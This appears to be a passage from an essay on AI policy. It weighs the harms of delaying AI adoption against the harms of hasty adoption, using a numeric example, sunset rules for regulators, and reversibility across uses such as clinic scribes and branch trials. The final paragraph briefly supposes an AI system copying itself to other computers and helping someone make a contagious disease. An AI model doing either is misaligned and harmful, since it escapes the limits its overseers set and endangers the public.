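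People may accept a temporary commitment more easily than a permanent one. If a 90-day wait turns out to be pointless, the loss is small, and the rule can lapse. But temporary powers often last longer than intended, and MacAskill's periods of 10, 20 and 40 years could begin with an emergency measure. It would be safer to have the rule end automatically unless a legislature renews it, and to settle in advance what evidence would justify renewal. The regulator should not decide whether its own powers continue.

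### The cost of waiting too long

Delay also harms people, though they are often harder to identify. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In the example, waiting is better than adopting now only if the total loss from delay is less than 4.5. If that loss is 2 a year, an organisation still undecided after two and a quarter years would have done better to adopt at the start.

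Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their examples are bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Old rules are sometimes real safeguards, but professions and firms that profit from them will naturally describe them that way even when they are not.

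Keeping an institution unchanged can also make it useless as a safeguard. A court that takes three years to decide a case cannot restrain a company that releases a new model every few months. If people see the court as an obstacle, they will find ways around it, and human oversight will disappear without anyone voting to abolish it. Someone who wants people to remain in charge therefore has a reason to speed up courts, regulators and drug trials.

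How long to wait should depend on how hard a mistake would be to undo, which varies widely between uses of AI. A clinic can stop using an AI scribe next month. Waiting for more information about the scribe makes little sense, because most of it will come from clinics that try it. If the organisation in the example has 100 similar branches and tests the system in one, it will lose about 0.15 instead of 15 if the system is bad, and it will have learned that the system is bad.

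Such a trial is safe only if any harm stays in the branch running the trial. The harm would spread if the system could copy itself to other computers or help somebody make a contagious disease. A government that has replaced its police with machines may be unable to reverse the decision. In these cases, the loss of 15 in the example greatly understates the harm, and the loss from a few months' delay is small by comparison.
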